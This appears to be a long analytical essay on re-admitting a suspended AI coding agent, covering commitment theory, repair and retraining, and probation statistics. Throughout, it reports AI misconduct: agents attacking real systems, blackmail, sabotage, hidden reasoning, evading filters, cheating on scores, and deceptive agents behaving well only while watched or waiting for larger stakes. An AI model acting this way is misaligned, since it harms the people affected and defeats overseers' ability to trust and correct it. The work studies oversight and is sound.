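The same pattern appears even when the owner cannot break her promises. In *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015), a planner that can commit to its promises must decide again and again whether to provide a service, and only the person asking knows how badly they need it. One example is a patient calling a nurse. The best scheme gives the person a budget of requests that the planner grants without question, and adjusts the budget after each choice. At first the planner provides the service only when it is worth the cost. Eventually it either provides the service every time or never provides it again.

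In *Repeated Delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2018), an agent wants to fund every project, and the principal rewards restraint now by allowing some bad projects later. Because the principal cannot commit to such rewards indefinitely, the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time. The organisation ends up earning less revenue at a higher rate of return. If an agent's permissions keep narrowing, the principal should therefore not assume that the agent has become worse, because the principal may have no credible way left to reward it.

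Whether an AI agent wants discretion for its own sake is as uncertain as whether it fears suspension. These models fit best where the agent or its vendor favours some choices, for example because the vendor earns more when the agent uses more computing time. Li and colleagues find that if the owner could see which projects were available, a patient owner and employee could go on cooperating with no permanent reward or punishment. This is easier with software, because the company can often see which options the agent had. A server log shows whether the internal site was working on the night of the public post, and therefore whether the agent had a permitted alternative. The company also does not need to reward a clean record with a permanent exemption from checks.

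### Keeping to the decision

Under the break-even rule, the company has a strong reason to relent after threatening permanent exclusion, because taking the agent back is worth 30 a day, or about 11,000 a year. This is a commitment problem, because the threat was useful before the post, but carrying it out afterwards costs the company that money and cannot undo anything.

Economists call an agreement *renegotiation-proof* if the parties would never jointly want to abandon its punishments when the time comes to carry them out. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin gave a standard definition for repeated dealings in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). Under the grim trigger, both sides are worse off after a breach than they would be if they forgave it, so they have reason to agree to start again. To avoid this, the punishment has to leave the injured party at least as well off as normal cooperation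 would, so that only the offender wants to cancel it.

A vendor's penalty for a breach can be a temporary discount. If the vendor cuts its fee by 25 a day for 60 days, it loses 1,500 and the company earns 55 a day instead of 30. The company has no reason to waive the discount, and it still gets the agent's work.

By contrast, Fuchs recommends that the principal not gain from punishing. The right design depends on who can see the breach. If a log that both sides trust proves it, the company can safely gain from the penalty, which makes the threat to punish credible. If only the company can judge, a penalty it gains from tempts it to invent breaches. A penalty that hurts both sides reduces that temptation but is a less credible threat.

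Grochulski and Zhang also studied contracts that the two sides can renegotiate. The best contract still includes some chance of termination if the principal has a valuable alternative, but it uses suspension and never terminates if the alternative is worth nothing. A company that wants its threat of dismissal to be credible should therefore keep a substitute ready, even if it rarely uses it.

Taking the agent back early may barely weaken deterrence of the agent itself, but it does somewhat weaken deterrence of the vendor and of other vendors that are watching.

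A valuable agent also creates pressure to make optimistic estimates. The team that relied on its forty reports a week may be the one estimating how many violations the checks would stop. With the original figures, an estimate of 90% predicts a gain of 30 a day, but if the true rate is 80%, the company loses 20 a day. Even honest people who need the agent by Friday will tend to accept the more hopeful figure. The company can write down the conditions for return before any incident and have someone without a deadline make the estimates.

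### Giving the decision to an independent group

The strictest published version of this idea applies to AI developers that discover *scheming*, meaning that a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. In *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a minimum standard for when a developer first finds that a model in normal use has done something as serious as trying to escape or sabotaging research. Under this standard, the developer should tell the public and stop virtually all use of that model and of every other model that is equally or more capable.

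The developer should not use any of these models again, even internally, unless an independent group with expertise in AI safety and no conflict of interest believes that using them is the best way for the developer to reduce risk. If a government has appointed a suitable group, that group should decide. The developer should publish the decision, the reasons for it and the group's membership before it resumes using the models. This applies even if the developer thinks it knows why the scheming arose and has fixed it in the new model.

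Under this standard, the group may consider only whether using the model would reduce risk, for example by helping to limit the dangers from other AI systems. Unlike the break-even rule, the standard does not count the 100 a day that the agent earns for its principal as a benefit. It also addresses the commitment problem, because the people who decide do not lose money while the model is idle. It covers other models of similar capability, so the developer cannot avoid it by switching to a closely related model.

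Developers may not follow the standard. Shlegeris guesses that companies that deploy models they know to be scheming will not be this responsible, and the commitment problem is a reason to share that doubt. Under the standard, a company would have to stop using its most valuable systems when it has the most to lose by stopping, and let outsiders decide when it may start again. A voluntary promise to do this can be renegotiated like any other threat, unless a law or contract makes breaking it expensive.

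Shlegeris also considers it somewhat morally dubious to keep deploying AI systems known to be scheming, because working against their developers makes it more plausible that they are unhappy with their situation. If he is right, reinstating an agent could harm the agent itself, which the break-even rule does not take into account.

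## Repairing the agent before it returns

A company that puts its coding agent back to work without changing anything will probably see another unsanctioned public post, because the same model with the same instructions and files will tend to do the same thing. Some repairs take an engineer five minutes, but others require the developer to retrain the model, and then it is hard to tell whether the training removed the fault or only stopped it from showing in tests.

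### Matching the repair to the cause

If an instruction was missing or vague, the repair is a clearer instruction, and both its wording and its position matter. Anthropic found this after several of its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and nobody had told them which systems they could attack. In an assessment updated in September 2026, Anthropic's researchers went back to moments near the harmful acts, changed one thing in the record and let the model continue.

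One change was a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, never stopped without the reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when it had taken one more step since, and 40% after three steps. The software company could therefore show the agent its rule about the internal site each time the agent opens the upload tool, instead of once at the start of the night.

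A fix does little if it targets the wrong cause. Claude Opus 4.7 had already realised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Adding evidence that the business was real therefore made little difference: the model accessed the company's system in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the evidence. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read from the system without changing anything. A note in the instructions prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

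An agent that keeps trying when it cannot finish its task needs a permitted way to give up. When Anthropic told an internal research model that it could end an impossible exercise without penalty by giving a valid reason, the model gave up every time within four steps of finding its target gone. Later in the same session, when it was already exploring the internet and wondering whether it was real, it gave up within ten steps only 40% of the time. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to quit did not work. The coding agent needs an instruction to leave a note and stop if the upload fails, and someone should check that it is able to do both.

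Narrower permissions limit the damage whatever the cause. They work particularly well against prompt injection, because a session that reads outsiders' documents rarely also needs permission to publish. But they don't change what the agent tries to do. Anthropic also tested a filter from its coding product that blocks actions that look dangerous. When it blocked an action, Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar. A filter may be enough for an agent that stops when blocked, but if the agent looks for another route, the company should take away its password or key.

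Correcting the environment is often the easiest repair, but it can leave a fault in the agent. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it still treats the models' conduct as a separate failure. Correcting the wrong address in the settings file would stop the coding agent's public posts, but the 40 copies out of 200 that missed that address would presumably miss the next wrong one too.

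Going back to an earlier version of the model is quick, but the earlier version has its own faults. In Anthropic's rebuilt version of the security exercise, the older Opus 4.7 committed a severely harmful act in 22% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. But on ordinary software work, Opus 4.7 tried to break out of its restricted workspace in 48% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the still older Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that rolls back needs to test the old version on its own tasks as carefully as it would a new one.

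### Testing the repair

The engineer starts by recreating the conditions on the night of the public post, as she did for the diagnosis, and runs the unrepaired agent first. That agent published the results in 40 of 200 earlier reruns. If it now publishes in none, her reconstruction has left out something that mattered, and the repaired agent's success in the same test wouldn't show that the repair worked.

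She then runs the repaired agent many times. If it publishes nothing in 200 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, since an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of a clean result. A single good run is weak evidence. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the research model recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack, which looked like good judgement. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns.

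Next she varies the conditions so that the agent cannot pass by recognising one file or one address. She can rename the sites, change the reason the upload fails, or replace the test results with customer invoices. Posting publicly should be correct in some versions, because an agent that has learned never to publish anything is also faulty.

Before the repair begins, she also sets some of the versions aside. Of 40, she might use 30 during the repair and keep 10 for the end. If the agent fails the last 10 and she adjusts the repair in response, those tests have become part of the repair, and she needs new ones.

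She can restart the agent just before the failure or from the beginning of the task. Restarting just before the failure takes little compute and keeps the exact circumstances, but the repaired agent then starts with a history of decisions it didn't make. Anthropic tested its newer models both ways. In 150 runs from the beginning of a rebuilt exercise, Claude Opus 5 committed a severely harmful act in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

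These rates are hard to interpret. The program that staged the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed set-up would probably give lower figures. In every run where the newer models did harm, they had also said, correctly, that the situation was simulated. They may have sensibly acted on that knowledge, or they may have been as ready as Mythos 5 to convince themselves that a situation was simulated.

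A model may recognize that it is being tested without mentioning it. In another post on auditing, Anthropic warns that a model's silence is far from enough to rule this out, and that a simulated deployment never perfectly matches a real one. The software company has an advantage here because it can replay real files against a private copy of its own website, so little in the test looks staged.

### Whether retraining removes a fault or hides it

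Training scores a model only on its outputs, so different changes to its weights can raise the score equally. A model that tends to publish private data may lose that tendency, or it may learn to avoid publishing only when the situation resembles the test. In a toy experiment, Anthropic trained two models on different descriptions of the values they should have, then on identical examples of cheese preferences. Because of the different descriptions, the models expressed different values in areas such as art and transport.

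Scoring errors also cause problems. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares a capable model to a student whose tests are marked by a less intelligent teacher. The student can learn to write what the teacher will mark correct, even when they know it is wrong.

After its Claude 4 models committed blackmail in tests, Anthropic tried to train the behaviour out of them (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas much like the tests, in which the assistant always refused the unethical option. This reduced average misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also gave ethical reasons for refusing, misconduct fell to 3%, and with about three times as much of this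 material, it fell to 1%.

Training on near-copies of the tests did not improve results on broader audits held out of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have made that test less informative without making the model much safer.

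Another set of examples looked quite different from the tests: a user faced the dilemma and asked the assistant for advice. Training on these did as well on the three tests as the largest set of near-copies, and better on the broader audit, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, misconduct was 19%. The experiments used small and mid-sized models and Anthropic's own tests, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that a zero on those tests rules out misconduct elsewhere.

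Training on good examples can also hide a fault without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which is known to make models give malicious answers on unrelated subjects too. They then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, and bad answers to the usual test questions almost disappeared. But when they asked for answers written as code, as in the insecure-code training, 0.41% were still bad. That is only about ten answers in 2,400, though it is ten times the rate on the ordinary questions.

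The gap was much wider when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad examples from the start. With 20% insecure code, the model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary questions and to 22% of those that asked for code. The researchers planted this fault themselves, and real training data may contain nothing so extreme. The good examples did reduce the bad behaviour. Still, an engineer who retests a repaired agent should reproduce the circumstances of the original failure, down to the file formats, because a simplified test may leave out the detail that triggers it.

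Developers can also hide a fault by penalising the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that models under direct pressure not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and keep misbehaving. OpenAI therefore put no such pressure on the reasoning of those two models. Confession training keeps a model's admissions out of its main score for a similar reason, because penalising admissions would teach the model to make fewer of them.

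Retraining seems to work better when it rewards the desired conduct in many different settings. Anthropic had built training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It dropped these tasks from the training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them more usable. It now calls this a mistake. The researchers later continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 for how far a model twisted evidence to justify carrying on, the half-trained version averaged 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the version with the extra tasks 2.8. Another model did the scoring, based on 60 test runs per version.

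### Letting AI systems search for the repair

Developers may soon leave much of this work to AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to repair ten faults in small open models, including deception, obeying planted instructions and exploiting flawed goals. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and checked its score.

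Each method was scored on how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If the untrained model got 40%, a method that raised this to 70% closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores. This mean multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on the third would get zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. No agent could therefore do well by improving on only one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

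For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not seen. The repairs mostly held up in adversarial conversations of one to five turns and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the automated methods closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the best human idea. The comparison favours the automated methods, because the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. When the agents worked towards one test instead of several, the repair did not carry over, which is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' findings.

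Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Someone under pressure to get the coding agent back could similarly rerun its test until it passed. If the agent still publishes in 1% of runs, there is a 13% chance that it won't publish in any of 200 runs. If the engineer repeats the 200-run test up to ten times and stops at the first clean result, the chance of getting one rises to 76%. She should decide on the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

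The study covers faults that researchers already knew how to measure, and it did not test whether the repairs survive further training on other tasks. The program that looked for cheating was also built on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share blind spots with the agents it checked. In a separate trial on a much stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8, the automated researcher reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The same auditing tool guided the search and produced that score, so the score is weaker evidence of behavior in unseen situations than the results of the ten smaller repairs.

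Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the larger danger is in research that people find hard to judge. Automated work there could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, so the developer would wrongly believe it had succeeded. A fault like the coding agent's is easier to judge because the company can see whether a file is on a public website.

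### Bumpers, and what happens after many attempts

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to repair models on the assumption that any one attempt may fail. The developer sets up several largely independent ways to detect a bad model, such as examining its internal workings, testing it in situations that tempt it to misbehave, reading its written reasoning and monitoring it after release.

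If one of these detectors finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, for example by comparing versions of the model from different stages of training. It then returns the model to a point before the fault appeared and trains it differently from there. The developer treats the cause because training directly against the warning sign might only hide the fault. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer should change its plan.

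The essay also raises the main objection, that repeating the training until a model passes selects for models that escape the detectors. Suppose that 90% of training attempts produce a bad model, that a sound model always passes and that the developer stops at the first model to pass. If a bad model has a 9% chance of passing, then 0.9 × 0.09 = 8.1% of attempts produce a bad model that passes and 10% produce a sound one. The model that finally passes is 45% likely to be bad. If only 10% of attempts produced bad models, the figure would be 1%. A long run of failures is worrying partly because it suggests that the training usually goes wrong. The risk is greater still if each change to the training also makes the next bad model a little harder to catch.

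Anthropic replies that the danger depends on the quality and variety of the detectors. With only two or three, a few attempts could cause trouble. With a full set of excellent ones, a developer might repeat the cycle thousands of times without making them ineffective. Anthropic concedes that nobody could be very confident of this, and recommends adding new detectors late in the process.

The arithmetic supports the reply if the detectors are independent. If each misses 30% of bad models, two together miss 9%, the figure above, and six miss 0.07%. The chance that the passing model is bad then drops from 45% to under 1%. But if 5% of bad models can tell when they are being tested and so get past all six, the chance rises back to 31%, and a seventh detector of the same sort would hardly change it. The essay therefore suggests that researchers who know all the detectors should try to build a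 bad model that gets past them. If they succeed, the detectors need work, but failure is only weak evidence of safety, because there are many other ways for a model to be bad.

The company's own tests can become unreliable in the same way. If the engineer rewrites the agent's instructions twenty times before it passes, she may have found wording that works on her 30 working tests and little else. She can check for this with the 10 versions she locked away and with other kinds of evidence, such as server logs from the agent's first restricted weeks back at work.

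### What a company can repair without the developer

The software company can do most of the work on the agent's surroundings itself. It can rewrite instructions, correct files, remove keys, add a way to stop, and choose among the versions the developer still offers. It can also build the reruns, and it should keep some of them hidden from both the developer and the agent so that nobody can train a new version to pass them.

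Some companies can change the weights too. Those that run an open model can retrain it as they like, and the half-hour training runs in Chen and colleagues' study suggest that this need not be expensive for a small model with a fault that is easy to measure. Others can pay a developer to train a private version on their own examples. Dubiński and colleagues made their models through OpenAI's version of this service. After training on 10,000 good examples, a model looked repaired on ordinary questions but still gave bad answers when the old cue appeared, which is a reason for companies to be cautious about this kind of repair.

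With a closed model, the company usually can't examine the model's internal workings or return it to an earlier stage of training. If the fault is carelessness, instructions and permissions may be enough to work around it. If the company suspects deception, it can't confirm from outside that the fault is gone, because it can test only the model's conduct. The company can send the developer the reruns that reproduce the failure and ask what caused it, what changed in training, and how the new version did on tests that weren't used in the repair. If the developer says only that it has retrained the model, that gives the company no reason to return the withdrawn permissions.

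## Setting the terms of probation

The repaired coding agent has passed its tests, and the company has to decide how it goes back to work. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026), an opinion piece for security managers, compares an agent on probation to a dog that has nipped someone. The household keeps the dog but muzzles it in public, logs what it does and restricts it further after another incident. The company has to define which restrictions will serve as the coding agent's muzzle and what counts as an incident.

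### What the terms should cover

The terms start with a list of the tasks the agent may do. This is safer than listing what it may not do, because the agent then has no authority to take an action that nobody thought of. The coding agent might run the nightly tests and draft reports, while an engineer publishes the reports and the agent has no key to the public site. Each permission should cover a specific task, since a good record of drafting reports is weak evidence of how the agent would handle customer data.

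The company should next set the largest loss it will accept. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a set of rules from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls for one limit on the impact of any single action and another on the cumulative impact. The company can set the first limit using its diagnosis, which gave a 16% chance that the agent is sound, 80% that it is careless and 4% that it is deceptive. Suppose, for simplicity, that the repair has not changed those figures. The agent would then do something unsanctioned in about 4.1% of tasks, or 1.6 times in a week of forty reports. If the engineer stops 90% of these, one gets through about every six weeks. A company willing to lose 100 a week on average can therefore allow tasks in which a slip costs up to about 600. The cumulative limit guards against a deceptive agent, which would choose the most damaging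 action open to it. The company should base that limit on what it could lose in one night if the agent misused all its permissions together.

The triggers for renewed suspension should have at least two levels of severity. A confirmed action outside the agent's authority, or any attempt to hide one, should lead to immediate suspension. The agent should be allowed some ordinary mistakes before it is suspended. An alarm alone should only pause the agent while someone investigates, because a monitor that raises a false alarm on 0.5% of tasks has a 39% chance of raising at least one in 100 tasks. A change to the agent should also count as a trigger. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for governing coding agents, would demote an agent automatically when a model upgrade pushes its test results past a threshold.

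Finally, the terms should specify who decides on demotion and promotion. Demotion can be automatic, but promotion should need a person's signature, because demoting a good agent takes the engineer a few days of reading, while promoting a bad one could cost 50,000. The person who signs should not be the one who needs the reports by Friday.

### What a clean record proves

The remaining term is the evidence required for promotion, usually a number of tasks without an incident. If an agent fails each task independently with probability p, the chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)^n. After n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

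Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons, who often report a complication rate of zero after a modest number of operations. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for *n* above 30. A surgeon who has lost no patients in 100 operations can claim only that the risk is probably below 3%.

| Clean tasks | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 40 reports a week |
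|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2.5 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 7.5 weeks |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 75 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | more than 14 years |

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks if it never fails, and about 4,700 if it fails once. Requiring a perfect record would reject many good agents, because even an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tasks.

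Few companies can wait 75 weeks, but they can often reduce the possible loss instead. In the earlier break-even calculation, the agent's work was worth 100 a day, or 12.5 a report. If a slip could cost 50,000, publishing without checks is worthwhile only when the failure rate is below 1 in 4,000. The agent would need about 12,000 clean reports, or nearly six years, to support a rate that low. If narrower permissions cap the loss at 1,000, the rate only needs to be below 1.25%, which 240 clean reports can support in six weeks.

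The bound is a cautious limit, and anyone who treats it as the expected failure rate will overestimate the harm the agent is likely to do. After 100 clean tasks the bound is 3%, but someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely should expect a rate of only about 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends using everything known about the case. For the coding agent, that includes the reruns that tested its repair.

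### When the tasks are not independent

The 3/n rule fails when one task's result helps predict the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several examples from safety-critical software. Inputs that cause failures tend to arrive together, as when a self-driving car meets a sudden change in road conditions and makes several mistakes in a row. A failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. Conditions can also get steadily harsher, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

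All three could affect the coding agent. Its forty weekly reports may share one template and one settings file, so they could all go right or wrong together. If each week's reports always did, 3,000 reports over 75 weeks would amount to 75 independent trials, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 4%. Running 200 copies at once completes 3,000 tasks in a few days, but the copies share the same weights and the same week's conditions.

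Salako and Zhao also found that if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the software, a long run without failures eventually lowers that confidence, and in some cases a run with a few failures is more reassuring than a run with none. When results come in streaks, a perfect run may be one long lucky streak of a bad system, while isolated failures are evidence that one failure does not make others more likely. The practical advice is to vary the probation tasks, with different projects, file formats and network faults, and to count a batch of near-identical reports as one.

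### How far past safe operation reaches

The company may care less about the failure rate than about whether the agent will get through the next month without a failure. Developers of self-driving vehicles face the same problem when they put a few vehicles on the road, gain confidence from their record, and then add more. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how much confidence that record can justify.

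Their method needs one judgement made in advance, which is the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault at all. It leaves open how often a faulty system would fail, and takes the most pessimistic answer. Suppose the system has now run for some time without a mishap, and the company wants to run it for *k* times as long again. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have stayed quiet so far. The probability of no mishap in the coming stretch is then

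(P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x),

and the method uses whichever *x* makes this smallest. With *P* at 82% and *k* at 1, the worst case is a fault with about a 48% chance of having stayed hidden until now, and the result is 95%. A fault that showed itself sooner would already have come to light, and a rarer one would probably stay quiet for a while longer.

The *confidence horizon* is the stretch over which confidence stays above the chosen level. The next table applies it to a coding agent with 400 clean reports. The multiples in the first four rows come from Bishop and colleagues, and the last row uses the same formula with the 16% from the diagnosis.

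| Confidence beforehand that there is no fault | Horizon as a multiple of past operation | Further reports with 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 2,000 |
| 82% | 1 | 400 |
| 72% | 0.5 | 200 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 80 |
| 16% | 0.06 | 25 |

Most of the confidence that an agent will behave well over the long term comes from the judgement made before the first report, so diagnosis and repair are worth more than a few extra weeks of probation.

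The horizon gets shorter in calendar time if the company keeps adding copies of the agent. With a constant number of copies and a multiple of 5, ten clean weeks support fifty more. If the company adds copies at a steady rate, total work grows with the square of time and the multiple falls to √(5 + 1) − 1, or about 1.45, so ten clean weeks support only fourteen or fifteen more. A sudden expansion shortens the horizon further. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a fleet of five vehicles runs for two years and then grows by ten vehicles a month, cutting the horizon to 10 months. Growing by three a month for the first year instead keeps it at 15.4 months or more.

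A single mishap removes all the confidence, because the calculation starts from the chance that the agent has no fault. The company should therefore start its count after the repair, and go back to diagnosis if the repaired agent fails. Bishop and colleagues say that one can rarely claim that a complex system built on machine learning has no faults. For such systems, the method works only as an approximation, over a period short enough that the expected number of failures is negligible.

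The method also assumes that the system and its mix of tasks stay the same, so a new model version breaks that assumption. In later research, summarised in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the old record can still count as evidence for a changed system if there is good reason to think the change was an improvement. Bishop and colleagues doubt that improvement can be assumed with machine learning, where attempted repairs may only move the failure rate up and down.

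Ending probation also changes the agent's conditions, because the engineer stops reading every report. This doesn't affect how often a careless agent makes mistakes, but it may greatly change how a deceptive agent behaves.

### Good conduct while watched

For the agent that hid its post, 100 clean tasks under observation raised the probability that it was deceptive, because they almost ruled out carelessness. The next table starts from the probabilities after the public post alone. It uses the same failure rates and the same assumption that a deceptive agent behaves perfectly whenever it knows an engineer will read its work.

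| Clean tasks while watched | Sound | Careless | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| 20 | 33% | 60% | 7% |
| 50 | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| 100 | 78% | 3% | 19% |
| 200 | 79% | under 0.1% | 21% |

After a hundred clean tasks, we can rule out carelessness, but deception is about five times as likely as before, even though the agent did nothing suspicious.

After the first hundred tasks, more of the same evidence adds almost nothing. If a deceptive agent makes innocent mistakes as often as a sound one, their records will look the same while they are watched, and the probability of deception stays at about 18% however long probation lasts.

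The remaining doubt matters a great deal for the decision. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) argue in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that a risk figure should include the chance that the safety assessment behind it is wrong, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where the assessment was wrong. Strigini (2025) gives an example with new airliner models. If 90% of them have an accident on one flight in 10 million and the other 10% on one in 100, a passenger who doesn't know which kind they are on faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad models.

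If a deceptive coding agent would misbehave in 2% of tasks once the checks stop, the same calculation gives an expected misbehavior rate of 0.6% after probation, down from 4.1% before. About two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the 19% chance that the agent is deceptive. The 2% may be too low, since it comes from a period when the engineer was still reading some of the reports.

To tell a sound agent from a deceptive one, the company needs situations in which they would act differently. One option is a task in which the agent could misbehave and has no reason to think it is being watched. Suppose a deceptive agent recognizes half of these tests and misbehaves in 20% of the rest, so that each test has a 10% chance of exposing it. Twenty clean tests would then cut the probability that the agent is deceptive from 19% to about 3%.

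That result assumes that each test independently has a 50% chance of fooling the agent. If instead half of all deceptive agents see through every test and the rest see through none, twenty clean tests leave the probability at 11%, and more tests of the same kind barely lower it. The company therefore gains more from a new kind of test than from repeating an old one. The timing of the tests also matters, and the schedule of checks should address it.

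The agent's behaviour after an accident can be more informative than a hundred clean reports. The engineer could arrange a harmless accident that no agent could avoid, for example by having a private copy of the internal site briefly show its pages to outsiders, and see whether the agent reports it. In the diagnosis, a deceptive agent hid an unsanctioned action 80% of the time and a sound one 1% of the time. If the same figures hold here, one open report lowers the probability of deception from 19% to about 5%. The test works only if the agent believes that nobody would otherwise notice the accident, because even a deceptive agent will report what it expects the engineer to find.

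The developer may be able to provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's conduct, by showing which part of training produced the original fault or by examining the model's internal workings for signs that it distinguishes tests from real work. A company without access to the weights has to ask the developer for this evidence, and can make it a condition of promotion.

### Starting small, and the agent that waits

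Probation usually begins with minor work. Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who each doubt whether the other will cooperate or betray them, and who together choose how much is at stake. In the pattern he studied, they begin with low stakes and raise them as they learn about each other. Only this pattern met his strong condition on renegotiation, which is that the partners must not want to abandon their plan midway. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that in the most efficient arrangements good and bad partners quickly reveal which they are, and that two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the start. For the software company, deep suspicion is therefore a reason to start with smaller tasks, but not necessarily a reason to refuse all of them.

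Starting with low stakes limits the loss if trust is misplaced. It can also lead a bad agent to behave well, because it can gain more later by protecting its reputation. Baghirov (2021), in *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, tested this in an online experiment using a three-period game. In each period, a principal decides whether to hire an agent that is probably bad, meaning that it prefers one particular action whatever the facts are. One group played with equal stakes throughout, while three others started with small stakes and increased them at different speeds. Principals earned more in the groups that started small, and agents had a stronger incentive to protect their reputations when the initial stakes were smaller. Baghirov notes that if the early stakes are high, this incentive disappears and a bad agent exploits the principal immediately.

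An agent that behaves well because it expects larger stakes later has not become trustworthy. *Optimal Delegation of Sequential Decisions* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2016) models a bureaucrat who delegates a series of decisions to a subordinate who may be biased. The bureaucrat's best plan is to delegate unimportant decisions first and important ones later. If there are enough periods and the subordinate starts with a poor reputation, a biased subordinate does exactly what the bureaucrat wants in the early periods and starts following its own preference only towards the end, so the early record contains no evidence about bias.

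Atakan and colleagues find that, if delay had no downside, the principal would like to assign trivial tasks for a long time and then promote the agent quickly. A software company should be wary of copying this. The principal in the model has to hand over every decision by the end and can choose only the order, whereas the company can keep the customer database closed to the agent permanently.

How fast the stakes rise affects whether a deceptive agent waits to misbehave. If the agent values next week at 0.95 of this week and the company raises the agent's limit by 10% a week, waiting a week is worth 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 times as much as misbehaving now, so the agent waits. If the limit rises by 3% a week, waiting is worth only 0.98 times as much, so the agent has a reason to misbehave early, while the damage is small. The break-even rate is about 5% a week. Raising the limit slowly does not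 protect the company against an agent that does not discount the future, because that agent will wait for any increase.

Before each promotion, the company should therefore assume that the agent has been waiting for the new permission in order to misbehave, and should go ahead only if the company could bear the loss. It should restart the count at each level, since 500 clean drafts are weak evidence about an agent that would misbehave only when it can publish. It should raise only one thing at a time, such as the number of reports or the loss limit, so that it can tell what caused a failure. It does not need to put the timetable for promotion in the agent's instructions.

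The company can also make the stakes look larger than they are. It could leave a fake key to the customer database, one that alerts the engineer when used, where the agent can reach it. An agent that has been waiting for a large opportunity may use the key, but one that recognises the trap will not, so an unused key is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems.

Perhaps a good record should never be enough to let an agent take irreversible actions without a person's approval. The software project Rig takes this position in its *Trust Model* documentation, which sorts an agent's actions into four tiers by how much damage they could do. Agents can earn autonomy in the lower tiers, but never automatically in the highest, where a person must always co-sign.

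### Two published schemes and the evidence behind them

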